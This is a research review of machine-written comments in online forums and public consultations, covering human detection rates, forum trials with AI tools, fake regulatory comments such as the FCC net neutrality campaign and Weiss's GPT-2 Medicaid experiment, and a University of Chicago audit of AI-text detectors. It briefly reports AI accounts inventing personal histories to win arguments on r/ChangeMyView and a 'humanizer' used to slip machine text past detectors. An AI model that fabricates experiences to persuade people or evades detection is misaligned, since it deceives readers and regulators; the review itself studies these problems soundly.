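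People also detect chatbots better when they know to look for them. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* describes a small experiment in which 21 women chatted with either a person or a chatbot. Those told that their partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, while those not told were right 52% of the time, about chance. Members of r/ChangeMyView were not warned either, and they could not question a comment's author as freely as they could a chat partner.

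### How well readers can tell

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers could tell real Reddit discussions from machine-written ones when they knew to look for a difference. The real discussions dated from December 2023 and covered everyday topics such as food, health and relationships. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B rewrote every comment, keeping the usernames, the pattern of replies and roughly the same number of words. Participants saw the real and generated versions side by side and were asked to pick the human one.

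After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, the remaining 203 participants made 1,205 choices and got 61% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama. The researchers suggest that Llama's training included more casual forum talk, and that GPT-4o writes like the polished assistant it was built to be.

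Participants were more accurate with eight comments than with one, but with sixteen their accuracy fell back towards chance, perhaps because they got tired. The 58 most successful participants said they relied mainly on style, such as formal wording and a lack of typos and slang. Some also noticed that the generated discussions contained few personal stories or real opinions. The Zurich comments were full of personal stories, so this clue would have misled readers.

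The models in the Collective Turing Test had only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users, with no character to play and no examples to copy. Someone who wants to deceive a forum can do more, such as fine-tune a model, which *When Detection Fails* (2025) tests on tweets and a later section discusses. Both models also date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. On the other hand, the participants were paid strangers, and a forum's regulars may know its habits better.

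People's accuracy was also close to chance in earlier studies, though the methods differ too much to show a clear trend. In 2022 another team ran a similar test with GPT-3, an older model, and participants spotted the generated discussions 59% of the time. But the "human" discussions were written by paid workers imitating Reddit. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people threads that mixed human replies with replies from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and asked them to mark the bots. They judged correctly 42% of the time, which looks worse than guessing. However, the human writers were playing characters based on the same kind of description the bots received, so their replies may have sounded unnatural too.

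*Is it Cake or is it AI?* summarises more recent work on social media posts, in which 565 people did about as well as chance when judging whether accounts were bots. Only two of the review's 24 results on text were clearly above 50%. That count probably slightly understates readers' ability, because the review counts each participant as a single judgement even where they made many, which widens the margins of error.

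Suppose readers do as well as participants in the Collective Turing Test, who chose correctly between two comments 61% of the time. Judging one comment at a time is harder, and under the standard statistical model of such choices, the equivalent accuracy is about 58%. During the experiment, r/ChangeMyView received an average of 7,000 posts a day, of which around 14 were the researchers'. Ignoring any other bots, a reader with 58% accuracy who judged every post would correctly flag 8 of the 14 and wrongly flag about 2,930 written by people.

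## Experiments that added AI writing to discussions

If machine-written comments did not harm discussions, it would matter less that readers can't spot them. Researchers can test whether they do harm by setting up small forums, adding AI writing to some, and comparing the results. A discussion can get worse in the quality of its posts, the range of views it covers, or how much readers trust it. AI writing can improve one of these while damaging another, and most trials measure only one or two.

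### Four writing tools in a small forum

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, recruited 680 people, a representative US sample, and put them in groups of five on a purpose-built forum that resembled Reddit. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. The rest had one of four tools, all running on GPT-4o:

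- **Chat:** an assistant in a sidebar that members could question up to eight times per topic.
- **Conversation starters:** ideas for how to reply to a particular comment.
- **Feedback:** advice on a draft before the member posted it.
- **Suggestions:** three finished replies to choose from, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

Every AI tool made comments longer. Members with the chat assistant averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in the control group. Those with chat or suggestions also became more likely to say that AI would help them join online discussions. Conversation starters spread comments more evenly among members and were the only tool that clearly made a comment more likely to get a reply.

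Members of the chat and conversation starter groups rated each other's comments as less informative and lower in quality than the control group did, and all four tools led to more dislikes. Many participants described the AI text as generic or robotic.

Members also rated the replies to their comments on a scale of 1 to 5. Møller and colleagues report that these ratings were significantly lower with every tool except suggestions. But when they adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics, only conversation starters clearly lowered the ratings, by about 0.3 points. So the tool that increased participation most also led to the lowest-rated replies, perhaps because it gave people something to post when they had little to say.

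The researchers also conclude that AI lowered the quality of later comments by people who weren't using it. The trial can't establish this, because everyone in a treated group had the same tool.

### Comments that look better on their own

*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found that people judged comments more constructive when AI had helped write them. Participants in India and the United States read homophobic or Islamophobic Reddit threads and were asked to write constructive replies. Some wrote alone, and others could ask GPT-4, now an old model, to rewrite their drafts. Other participants then compared the comments in pairs. They were 8.5 times more likely to pick a comment written by GPT-4 alone as more constructive than one written by a person alone, and 3.2 times more likely to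 pick one that a person had written with GPT-4's help.

Part of the disagreement with Møller and colleagues probably comes from who did the judging. The raters in this study compared comments addressed to other people, while Møller's participants rated replies to what they had just said. A reply can be polite and balanced and still miss the other person's point. "Constructive" is also a narrower standard than "valuable to the discussion".

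GPT-4 often distorted the views of the people it was helping, especially those whose positions lay between the extremes. Readers of the finished comment can't see the distortion. A forum full of such comments would look more constructive but represent its members' views less accurately.

### The range of arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot that adds missing arguments to discussions. They asked 66 European experts about the use of AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from the answers. Groups of four or five people in the UK then discussed the subject for ten minutes. At two, five and eight minutes, a model compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted an argument that nobody had mentioned, starting with "Have you considered". The first trial had 1,786 participants. The second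 had 2,611 and included versions of the bot that were openly labelled as AI.

| How the bot appeared in the second trial | Different arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | 16.6 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 17.4 |

The AI label made no significant difference. Measured per person, the gain was significant for both moderators but not for either version that posed as an ordinary participant.

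The researchers left the bot's own posts out of the count, but they counted arguments from the same list that the bot used. The bot posted three arguments in each discussion, and groups gained one or two, so participants may have taken up what it suggested. That does widen a discussion, but it doesn't show that people thought of more arguments themselves. The value of the gain also depends on the list. These arguments came from a broad panel of experts, but a bot given a lobbyist's list might spread those arguments just as well.

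Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, found a broadening effect that doesn't depend on a list. Over four days, 221 students shared Thanksgiving memories in nine threads. Three threads had no AI, three had agents with no particular character, and three had agents with personas based on data about real Reddit users. An agent got a turn after every two human comments, so about a third of the comments in the six threads with agents were machine-written. The agents weren't labeled, although everyone was told in the consent form that AI might take part.

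Without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% with the plain agents and 21% with the personas. The students' own posts also became more varied, scoring 0.40 for similarity in meaning without AI and about 0.30 with it. With only three threads per condition, a few unusual stories could account for some of that difference. More replies didn't lead to more posting overall, since 56% of students posted a second time without AI, compared with 55% and 58% in the two AI conditions.

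Chakraborty and colleagues also had agents continue real Reddit discussions with no people involved. The AI comments were much more alike than the human originals, with similarity scores of 0.54 for plain agents and 0.46 for agents with personas, against 0.23 for the originals. Yet adding some AI comments to a thread seemed to broaden what people wrote. The effect on variety probably depends on the share of comments that are machine-written. A thread that is one-third machine-written may gain variety, while one that is nine-tenths machine-written would mostly contain similar comments. None of these trials varied that share to find where the effect reverses.

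Researchers can also describe the same change as a gain or a loss. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a network of 25 positions for eight rounds. At each position, a person or a model picked the statement that the group would most likely agree with and reworded it. The researchers scored each statement as for, against or neutral, and measured polarisation as the variance of the scores, which ended at 0.45 with people only and 0.20 with an equal mix of people and models. They describe the mixed network as less polarised, but it could equally be called less varied, and the statements against the claim disappeared from it. The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the gap may be due to chance.

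Variety may also depend on what people use AI for. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) found that when people wrote metaphors, AI help with ideas made the whole pool of metaphors less varied, while AI help with polishing left the variety almost intact. This may not hold for online arguments, but if it does, a post polished with AI does less harm to variety than a machine-written one.

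### Groups that have to decide something

The best evidence that AI can improve a discussion comes from groups whose task had a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. All members saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. Each member's facts favored the wrong candidate, so a group could identify the right one only by pooling what its members knew.

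Some groups had a GPT-5 facilitator that did not have the answer. It could summarise the chat, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early consensus, but it posted only when a separate check rated the message useful enough. Fifteen of 46 groups without the facilitator unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

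Part of that gain may come from groups agreeing more often rather than reasoning better, because a group with two correct votes out of three counted as a failure, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. But groups with a shared facilitator also mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) similarly reports that groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts than groups without one, while human facilitators made no significant difference.

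Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found no such improvement on a task with no right answer. In two studies with 879 participants, groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation in the transcripts was about as unequal as before. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the result.

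The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the contrast. A facilitator's summary or prompt can bring out a fact that one member is holding back, but the charity groups disagreed about values, so there was no missing fact to bring out. Facilitation also differs from most machine-written forum posts, which add opinions and claims of their own.

### Whether a label weakens the message

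In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers discount an argument once they know that a model wrote it. If they did, labels would remove much of the danger of machine-written persuasion. Each of the 1,601 Americans in the study read a GPT-4o message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers credited the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author.

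On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The effects of messages with an AI label and messages with no label differed by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.8 points. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. More than nine in ten people who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

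Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written than when they were labeled as human-written. Those judgments don't show whether people changed their minds, which Gallegos and colleagues tested by measuring people's views before and after reading.

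Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure by having 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 when it had no label and by 13.1 when it had a prominent AI label. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

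The plain label may have failed because nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. On a forum, many readers would not know that a post was written by AI unless it was labelled, so the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is the better guide there. Among its participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

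More explicit warnings don't always work either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings that a chatbot tends to flatter its users. The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. Revealing a specific hidden instruction, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, may work better than warning about a general tendency. But it depends on whoever runs the accounts publishing the instructions honestly, which someone running a covert campaign would not do.

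### Trust and suspicion

Labels do affect how readers see the poster. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. If this holds on forums, members have a reason to hide their AI use, because a label would make others trust them less even though their argument would persuade about as well.

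People also suspect AI where there is none. At the end of the Thanksgiving study, between 61% and 66% of participants in each condition thought that someone in their discussion was an AI, including 61% of those in threads that only people had written. The warning on the consent form had made participants suspicious but had not helped them judge accurately.

In the trial by Møller and colleagues, participants in the control group suspected 14% of the other members of using AI, compared with 38–44% in the groups with AI tools. Participants in those groups had a tool on their own screens and could easily guess that the others did too, so their greater suspicion may not reflect better judgement.

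The trials that put AI into a discussion measured different things, which is one reason why their conclusions seem to conflict:

| Trial | Quality of single posts | Variety of views | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | Lower ratings with some tools | Not measured | More suspicion of AI use |
| Shahid and colleagues | More constructive | Not measured | Not measured |
| Vuk and colleagues | Not measured | More arguments | Discussion felt less representative |
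| Chakraborty and colleagues | Not measured | More varied human posts | Same suspicion with or without AI |
| Gaubert and colleagues | Not measured | Less spread of opinion | Not measured |
| Parisi and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | More trust in the process |

### What short trials leave out

Most of these discussions lasted five or ten minutes, and the longest lasted four days. The participants were strangers who received money or course credit. These conditions matter most for testing the lemons model, in which a forum declines because careful writers stop posting. People who must comment to be paid can't respond that way, so a trial can show that readers like machine-written comments less, but not whether anyone would leave because of them.

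Paid trials can also exaggerate effects. In the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, one assigned conversation changed people's views far more than eight weeks of quiet persuasion. The subject seldom came up in everyday use. After five weeks, only a third of the persuasion group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to bring it up more often. Participants in a forum trial likewise read and answer comments they might scroll past at home.

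Other effects may take longer than a trial to appear. On a real forum, members learn who is reliable, moderators get tired, and newcomers copy the style they see. A group that meets for ten minutes has no moderators or established reputations. The researchers also decided how much AI text each group received and gave the bots helpful or harmless aims, but nobody controls either on an open site. The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView, for example, invented personal histories to win arguments.

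The persona agents in the Thanksgiving study also wrote as if they had personal experiences, and 94% of their comments were in the first person. A made-up holiday memory does little harm in a class exercise, but on a forum where people ask about medicines or heat pumps, someone might act on a made-up experience. None of these trials measured that kind of harm.

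## Machine-written comments sent to regulators

Regulators also have to rely on what strangers write to them. In the United States, an agency that wants to make a rule must publish its proposal and give the public at least 30 days to comment. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes this procedure, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency must consider every relevant comment and explain its decisions in light of them when it issues the final rule. It doesn't have to do what any commenter asks, and it may ignore comments that are clearly irrelevant, duplicated or sent under a false name.

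Agencies must consider the comments they receive, so they are easy to overwhelm. A 2002 law requires them to accept comments online, usually through a web form. Anyone with a chatbot can write a comment in seconds, but agency staff still have to read it.

People can also fake the number of comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to respond to public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many arrive. But journalists report the totals as a measure of public feeling, and until September 2026 anyone could inflate the totals on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, without a language model. When a commenter attached a file, the form asked how many people it represented and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*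 (2026), Marcum and Haddad describe testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the site had posted 164,654.

### Net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million were fake.

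Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. According to internal documents that the investigators obtained, the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and the investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million on the same side. Weiss wrote before the attorney general's report and relied on earlier text analyses that had put the fakes overwhelmingly on the side of repeal.

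The industry campaign hired firms that collect and sell people's contact details. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one firm that claimed its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign comments, though none of them had signed anything. The firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a data breach and most of the others from an earlier campaign. Three other firms agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

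Much of the wording came from templates. Weiss shows a sentence with eight parts, each with three interchangeable phrasings, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. One campaign of this type sent 1.3 million comments. Templates leave a pattern, and according to an essay quoted on Schneier on Security (2021), the scheme was discovered because it was "relatively crude". Better writing would have hidden the templates, but investigators could still have traced the names to a data breach.

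The FCC voted 3–2 to repeal net neutrality rules in December 2017. It had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so the fake comments probably did more to justify the decision than to change anyone's mind.

### Idaho, 2019

Weiss tested what would happen without the templates. In October 2019 the federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's plan to make some recipients report their work. Courts had already blocked similar plans in three other states, partly because officials had not dealt with comments showing that the plans worked against Medicaid's purpose. Comments in such consultations can therefore have legal weight.

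Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states, after swapping in Idaho's place names and governor. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop submitted these over four days. After 897 comments the website stopped responding to the laptop, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss's comments made up 55% of the 1,810 the agency received. Weiss planned to withdraw them as soon as the consultation closed and to give the agency a list of them.

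Weiss then asked paid online workers to tell these comments from the others. The 108 who passed an easy qualifying test each judged 20 comments and were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. All the texts were under 500 characters, and Weiss had already removed the half of the generated ones that made least sense. The real comments may also have been hard to recognise, because advocacy groups often give their supporters standard wording. Agency staff who read hundreds of comments in a row might do better. But GPT-2 is primitive by current standards, and someone repeating the exercise today would not need to discard half the output.

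### Letters to state legislators, 2020

A year later, Kreps and Kriner ran a similar experiment on politicians. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, then produced more letters in the same style. The researchers sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 state legislators, randomly choosing a human-written or machine-written letter for each, and counted the replies.

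Legislators answered the human-written letters about two percentage points more often overall, but there was no difference on three of the six issues. A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, not that anyone checked who wrote it or that the letter influenced a vote. The experiment used a model from before ChatGPT, so it is now a historical baseline.

### The South Coast vote, 2025

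In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails were sent through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, revealed the company's role.

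The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weak. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, although the company offers it to clients. The agency found the emails' language and metadata suspicious but, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, never established that a model wrote them.

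The second claim is that the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was advertising his own work. The board had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting complained about the cost.

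The most serious evidence came when staff wrote to 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name. With only five replies, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who replied may differ from those who didn't. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

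Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people disowned emails about air-quality rules that a campaign had sent through another platform, Speak4. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports calls for an official investigation, though the Sierra Club is an interested party because it supported the South Coast rules.

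The developer of an Ohio solar farm found at least 34 opposing comments whose authors had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county, according to WYSU (2026). Nobody has shown that AI wrote them. The state's siting board refused the permit in March 2026 despite the apparently fake comments. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board found the project did not serve the public interest, though it met every other legal requirement.

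### Comments as reasons and comments as counts

Some comments offer a reason. One of Weiss's machine-written comments objected that the red tape in Idaho's plan would push people off Medicaid even if they followed the rules. An official can check this claim against what happened in other states, and the objection is just as good as if an Idaho resident had thought of it.

Other comments only state that one citizen supports or opposes a proposal. Another of Weiss's comments read, "I support Governor Little's efforts to overhaul Idaho's Medicaid program." It contains no claim that an official could check, and it has no value if nobody in Idaho holds that opinion.

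*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that the outrage over the FCC comments "rests on a fundamental misconception" of how agencies make rules. It holds that agencies should weed out fakes, but that fakes don't undermine a rule that is based on reasons. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) similarly concluded that such comments were not a crisis, though it recommended that agencies take precautions.

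This argument is persuasive for federal agencies, at least in law. It is less persuasive for the South Coast board, whose members include local politicians, or the Ohio board, which treated local opposition as part of the public interest. PV Tech's *Rejected 94MW Ohio solar project 'raises serious questions' about process* quotes an environmental group that joined the Ohio case and objected that the board put the volume of comments above their substance.

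A flood of machine-written comments can also make it harder for regulators to find the reasons people give. When an advocacy campaign sends thousands of identical letters, the US Environmental Protection Agency often posts one to represent them all. For a recent rule on protected waters, it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 that represented mass campaigns. If a model has worded every letter differently, staff have to work out that the letters make the same point before they can group them. Agencies increasingly use AI to sift comments, which could help staff do this.

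Personal accounts fit neither category neatly. Another of Weiss's comments began, "I have been a social worker for over 35 years", and described families who struggled to reach appointments. As with the heat pump, this is a reason to worry about the plan only if the social worker exists.

The distinction also shows why who agreed to a comment matters more than who wrote it. A resident who asks a chatbot for a letter, reads it and signs it has still expressed an opinion, while someone whose name a firm copied from a stolen list has not, even if a person wrote the letter. At South Coast, then, the number of people who agreed to the emails matters more than whether AI wrote them.

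AI changes how much effort a letter represents, as it does for forum posts. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that the public engagement system relies on that effort. One-click form letters already took very little effort, but officials could recognise them.

### What agencies have done since

The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question about numbers from the comment form on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. An aircraft maintenance order for a single Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. In October, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

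South Coast is considering a secure portal that would check that commenters are human. Ohio's regulators had done little by August 2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*.

Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, would clarify that "person" and "member of the public" in California's open-meeting and public-records laws do not include AI systems. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records votes of 74–0 and 37–0 before the bill went to the governor on 28 August. The bill would settle what to do with comments from autonomous programs, but it would not help an agency recognise them. Both the FCC fakes and the disputed California emails carried real people's names.

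In Ireland, the Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals over requests for environmental records, stopped taking appeals by email in April 2026. It now accepts them only by post or through a web form with a word limit. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes officials who worried that long AI-written appeals made it easy to miss the argument. One official noted that people could paste AI text into the form, and another that the change might shut out people who struggle with websites. The office has seen many more people using AI to write appeals, but no evidence of automated appeals. Each appeal already costs €50.

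Other public bodies report the same rise. Kommersant (2026), summarising an article in The Guardian, quotes a senior caseworker in Britain's Labour Party as saying that people now use AI in some way to write half of the emails the party receives. The researcher Chris Schmitz has collected 84 cases of rising submissions to public bodies in 11 jurisdictions. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article about the study, gives the example of Britain's housing ombudsman, where complaints rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the increases. Volume can also grow without AI, since comments on US federal rules already averaged 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025, up from 279,000 in the eight years before.

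Some of the new submissions come from people with good claims who previously would not have made them well. Word limits, fees and identity checks deter these people as well as fake commenters. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, recommends verifying that commenters are human where feasible, holding more public hearings, and regularly surveying people known to use a service. Surveys suit questions about how many people hold a view, because the agency chooses whom to ask, so a campaign can't add to the total by sending more letters.

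## The Chicago audit of AI-text detectors

A forum whose readers can't spot machine-written posts can try detection software instead. Companies that sell detectors advertise near-perfect results, including 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram and 99.39% accuracy for GPTZero, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Two University of Chicago researchers, Jabarian and Imas (2025), tested such claims in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, using texts whose origin they knew. The best detector did almost as well as its maker claimed, but it did less well on very short texts, such as many forum comments.

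### What the audit tested

Jabarian and Imas gathered 1,992 texts written before 2020, early enough to rule out AI. They included 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each wrote a text of similar length on the same topic as each original, for a total of 7,968 machine-written texts.

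The researchers ran every text through three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free one that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's output. Each scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine).

The Amazon reviews averaged 80 words and the restaurant reviews 133, which makes them the closest texts in the audit to forum comments. But some of the very short machine-written texts were poor imitations. In one example, the original was a one-line joke about people of short stature from a 2002 blog. GPT-4.1 responded with a note on respectful language, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write the joke. Refusals are easy to recognise and unlikely to be posted on a forum. If many of the shortest texts were like this, the audit makes detection look easier than it is.

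### From a score to a verdict

A detector scores each text and flags it as machine-written if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The companies don't disclose their thresholds, so Jabarian and Imas first applied the same ones to every detector. At 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human texts and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the machine-written ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human texts but missed 37% of the texts Claude Opus 4 wrote.

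The same number can mean different things on different detectors, so the researchers also looked for the best threshold for each detector in each genre. They chose the one that maximised Youden's J, a standard statistic:

J = (share of machine-written texts caught) − (share of human texts flagged).

This rule treats a percentage point of either error as equally bad, but a forum might not. Suppose one threshold catches 98% of machine-written posts and flags 1% of human ones, for a J of 0.97, while a stricter threshold catches 95% and flags 0.1%, for a J of 0.949. Under the rule, the first threshold is better. But in a forum with 500 machine-written posts and 9,500 human ones, the stricter threshold would miss only 15 more machine-written posts and wrongly flag about 85 fewer human ones.

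With the thresholds that maximised J, the detectors made these errors on reviews. The ranges cover the four models:

| Detector | Amazon reviews: human texts flagged | Amazon reviews: machine texts missed | Restaurant reviews: human texts flagged | Restaurant reviews: machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 0.75% | 0–2% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 1.0% | 2–7% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
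| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 31% | 26–51% | 52% | 17–33% |

On news, blogs, novels and résumés, all three commercial detectors flagged 1% of human texts or fewer, and Pangram flagged almost none.

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to count errors. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels, so a forum that wanted similar results would have to find its own threshold using posts whose authorship it knew. The samples are also small. A rate of 0.5% on Amazon reviews is one review out of 200, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

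Error rates rose again on texts under 50 words, which made up 8% of the collection. Among these, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Originality.ai did not score some texts because they were too short. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 22%, but judging by these percentages, there were probably only nine such items.

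Jabarian and Imas also passed the machine-written texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get past detectors. GPTZero then missed about half of them or more in most genres, while Pangram never missed more than 5%. The rewritten samples in the paper are often clumsy, and one garbles the story it was meant to retell, so evading detection this way might make a post worse.

### Policy caps

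Jabarian and Imas argue that anyone using a detector should first decide what share of human texts it may wrongly flag, a limit they call a policy cap. A forum might set the cap at 0.5%, adjust each detector's threshold to meet it, and then compare how many machine-written texts each detector misses. Using the same cap makes the detectors comparable, because a score of 0.7 means different things on different detectors.

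| Most human texts a detector may flag | Pangram misses | Originality.ai misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

The free detector missed at least 96% of machine-written texts at all three caps.

GPTZero gave about 0.7% of the human texts scores so high that no threshold could separate them from the machine-written ones. It therefore missed almost no machine-written texts under a 1% cap on false positives, but under a 0.5% cap it could not flag anything.

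The company GPTZero objects that the researchers used an average of its scores for individual sentences instead of its verdict on the whole document, which it says customers should use. When it reran the test with that verdict, it reported one false positive in 1,992 human texts and a detection rate of 99.3% for machine-written texts, compared with the 98.9% it calculated for Pangram.

This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The objection about the field is plausible, since averaging over sentences could easily produce the bunched scores behind the 100% in the table. The new ranking is less convincing because the company ran a December 2025 version of its detector, months after the audit came out, and apparently compared it with results Pangram had given for the original study. The company says it did not explicitly train on the audit's texts.

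The caps give little indication of how well detectors work on comments, because Jabarian and Imas applied them to the whole collection, half of which was long excerpts from novels. A detector can keep to a cap of 0.5% overall and still exceed it on short reviews, as Pangram did on restaurant reviews when the researchers tuned it for them.

### How many flags are wrong

The audit's error rates make it possible to work out how reliable a flag would be on a forum. With a base rate of *b*, the share of all flags that land on human posts is

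(1 − *b*) × FPR ÷ [(1 − *b*) × FPR + *b* × (1 − FNR)],

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

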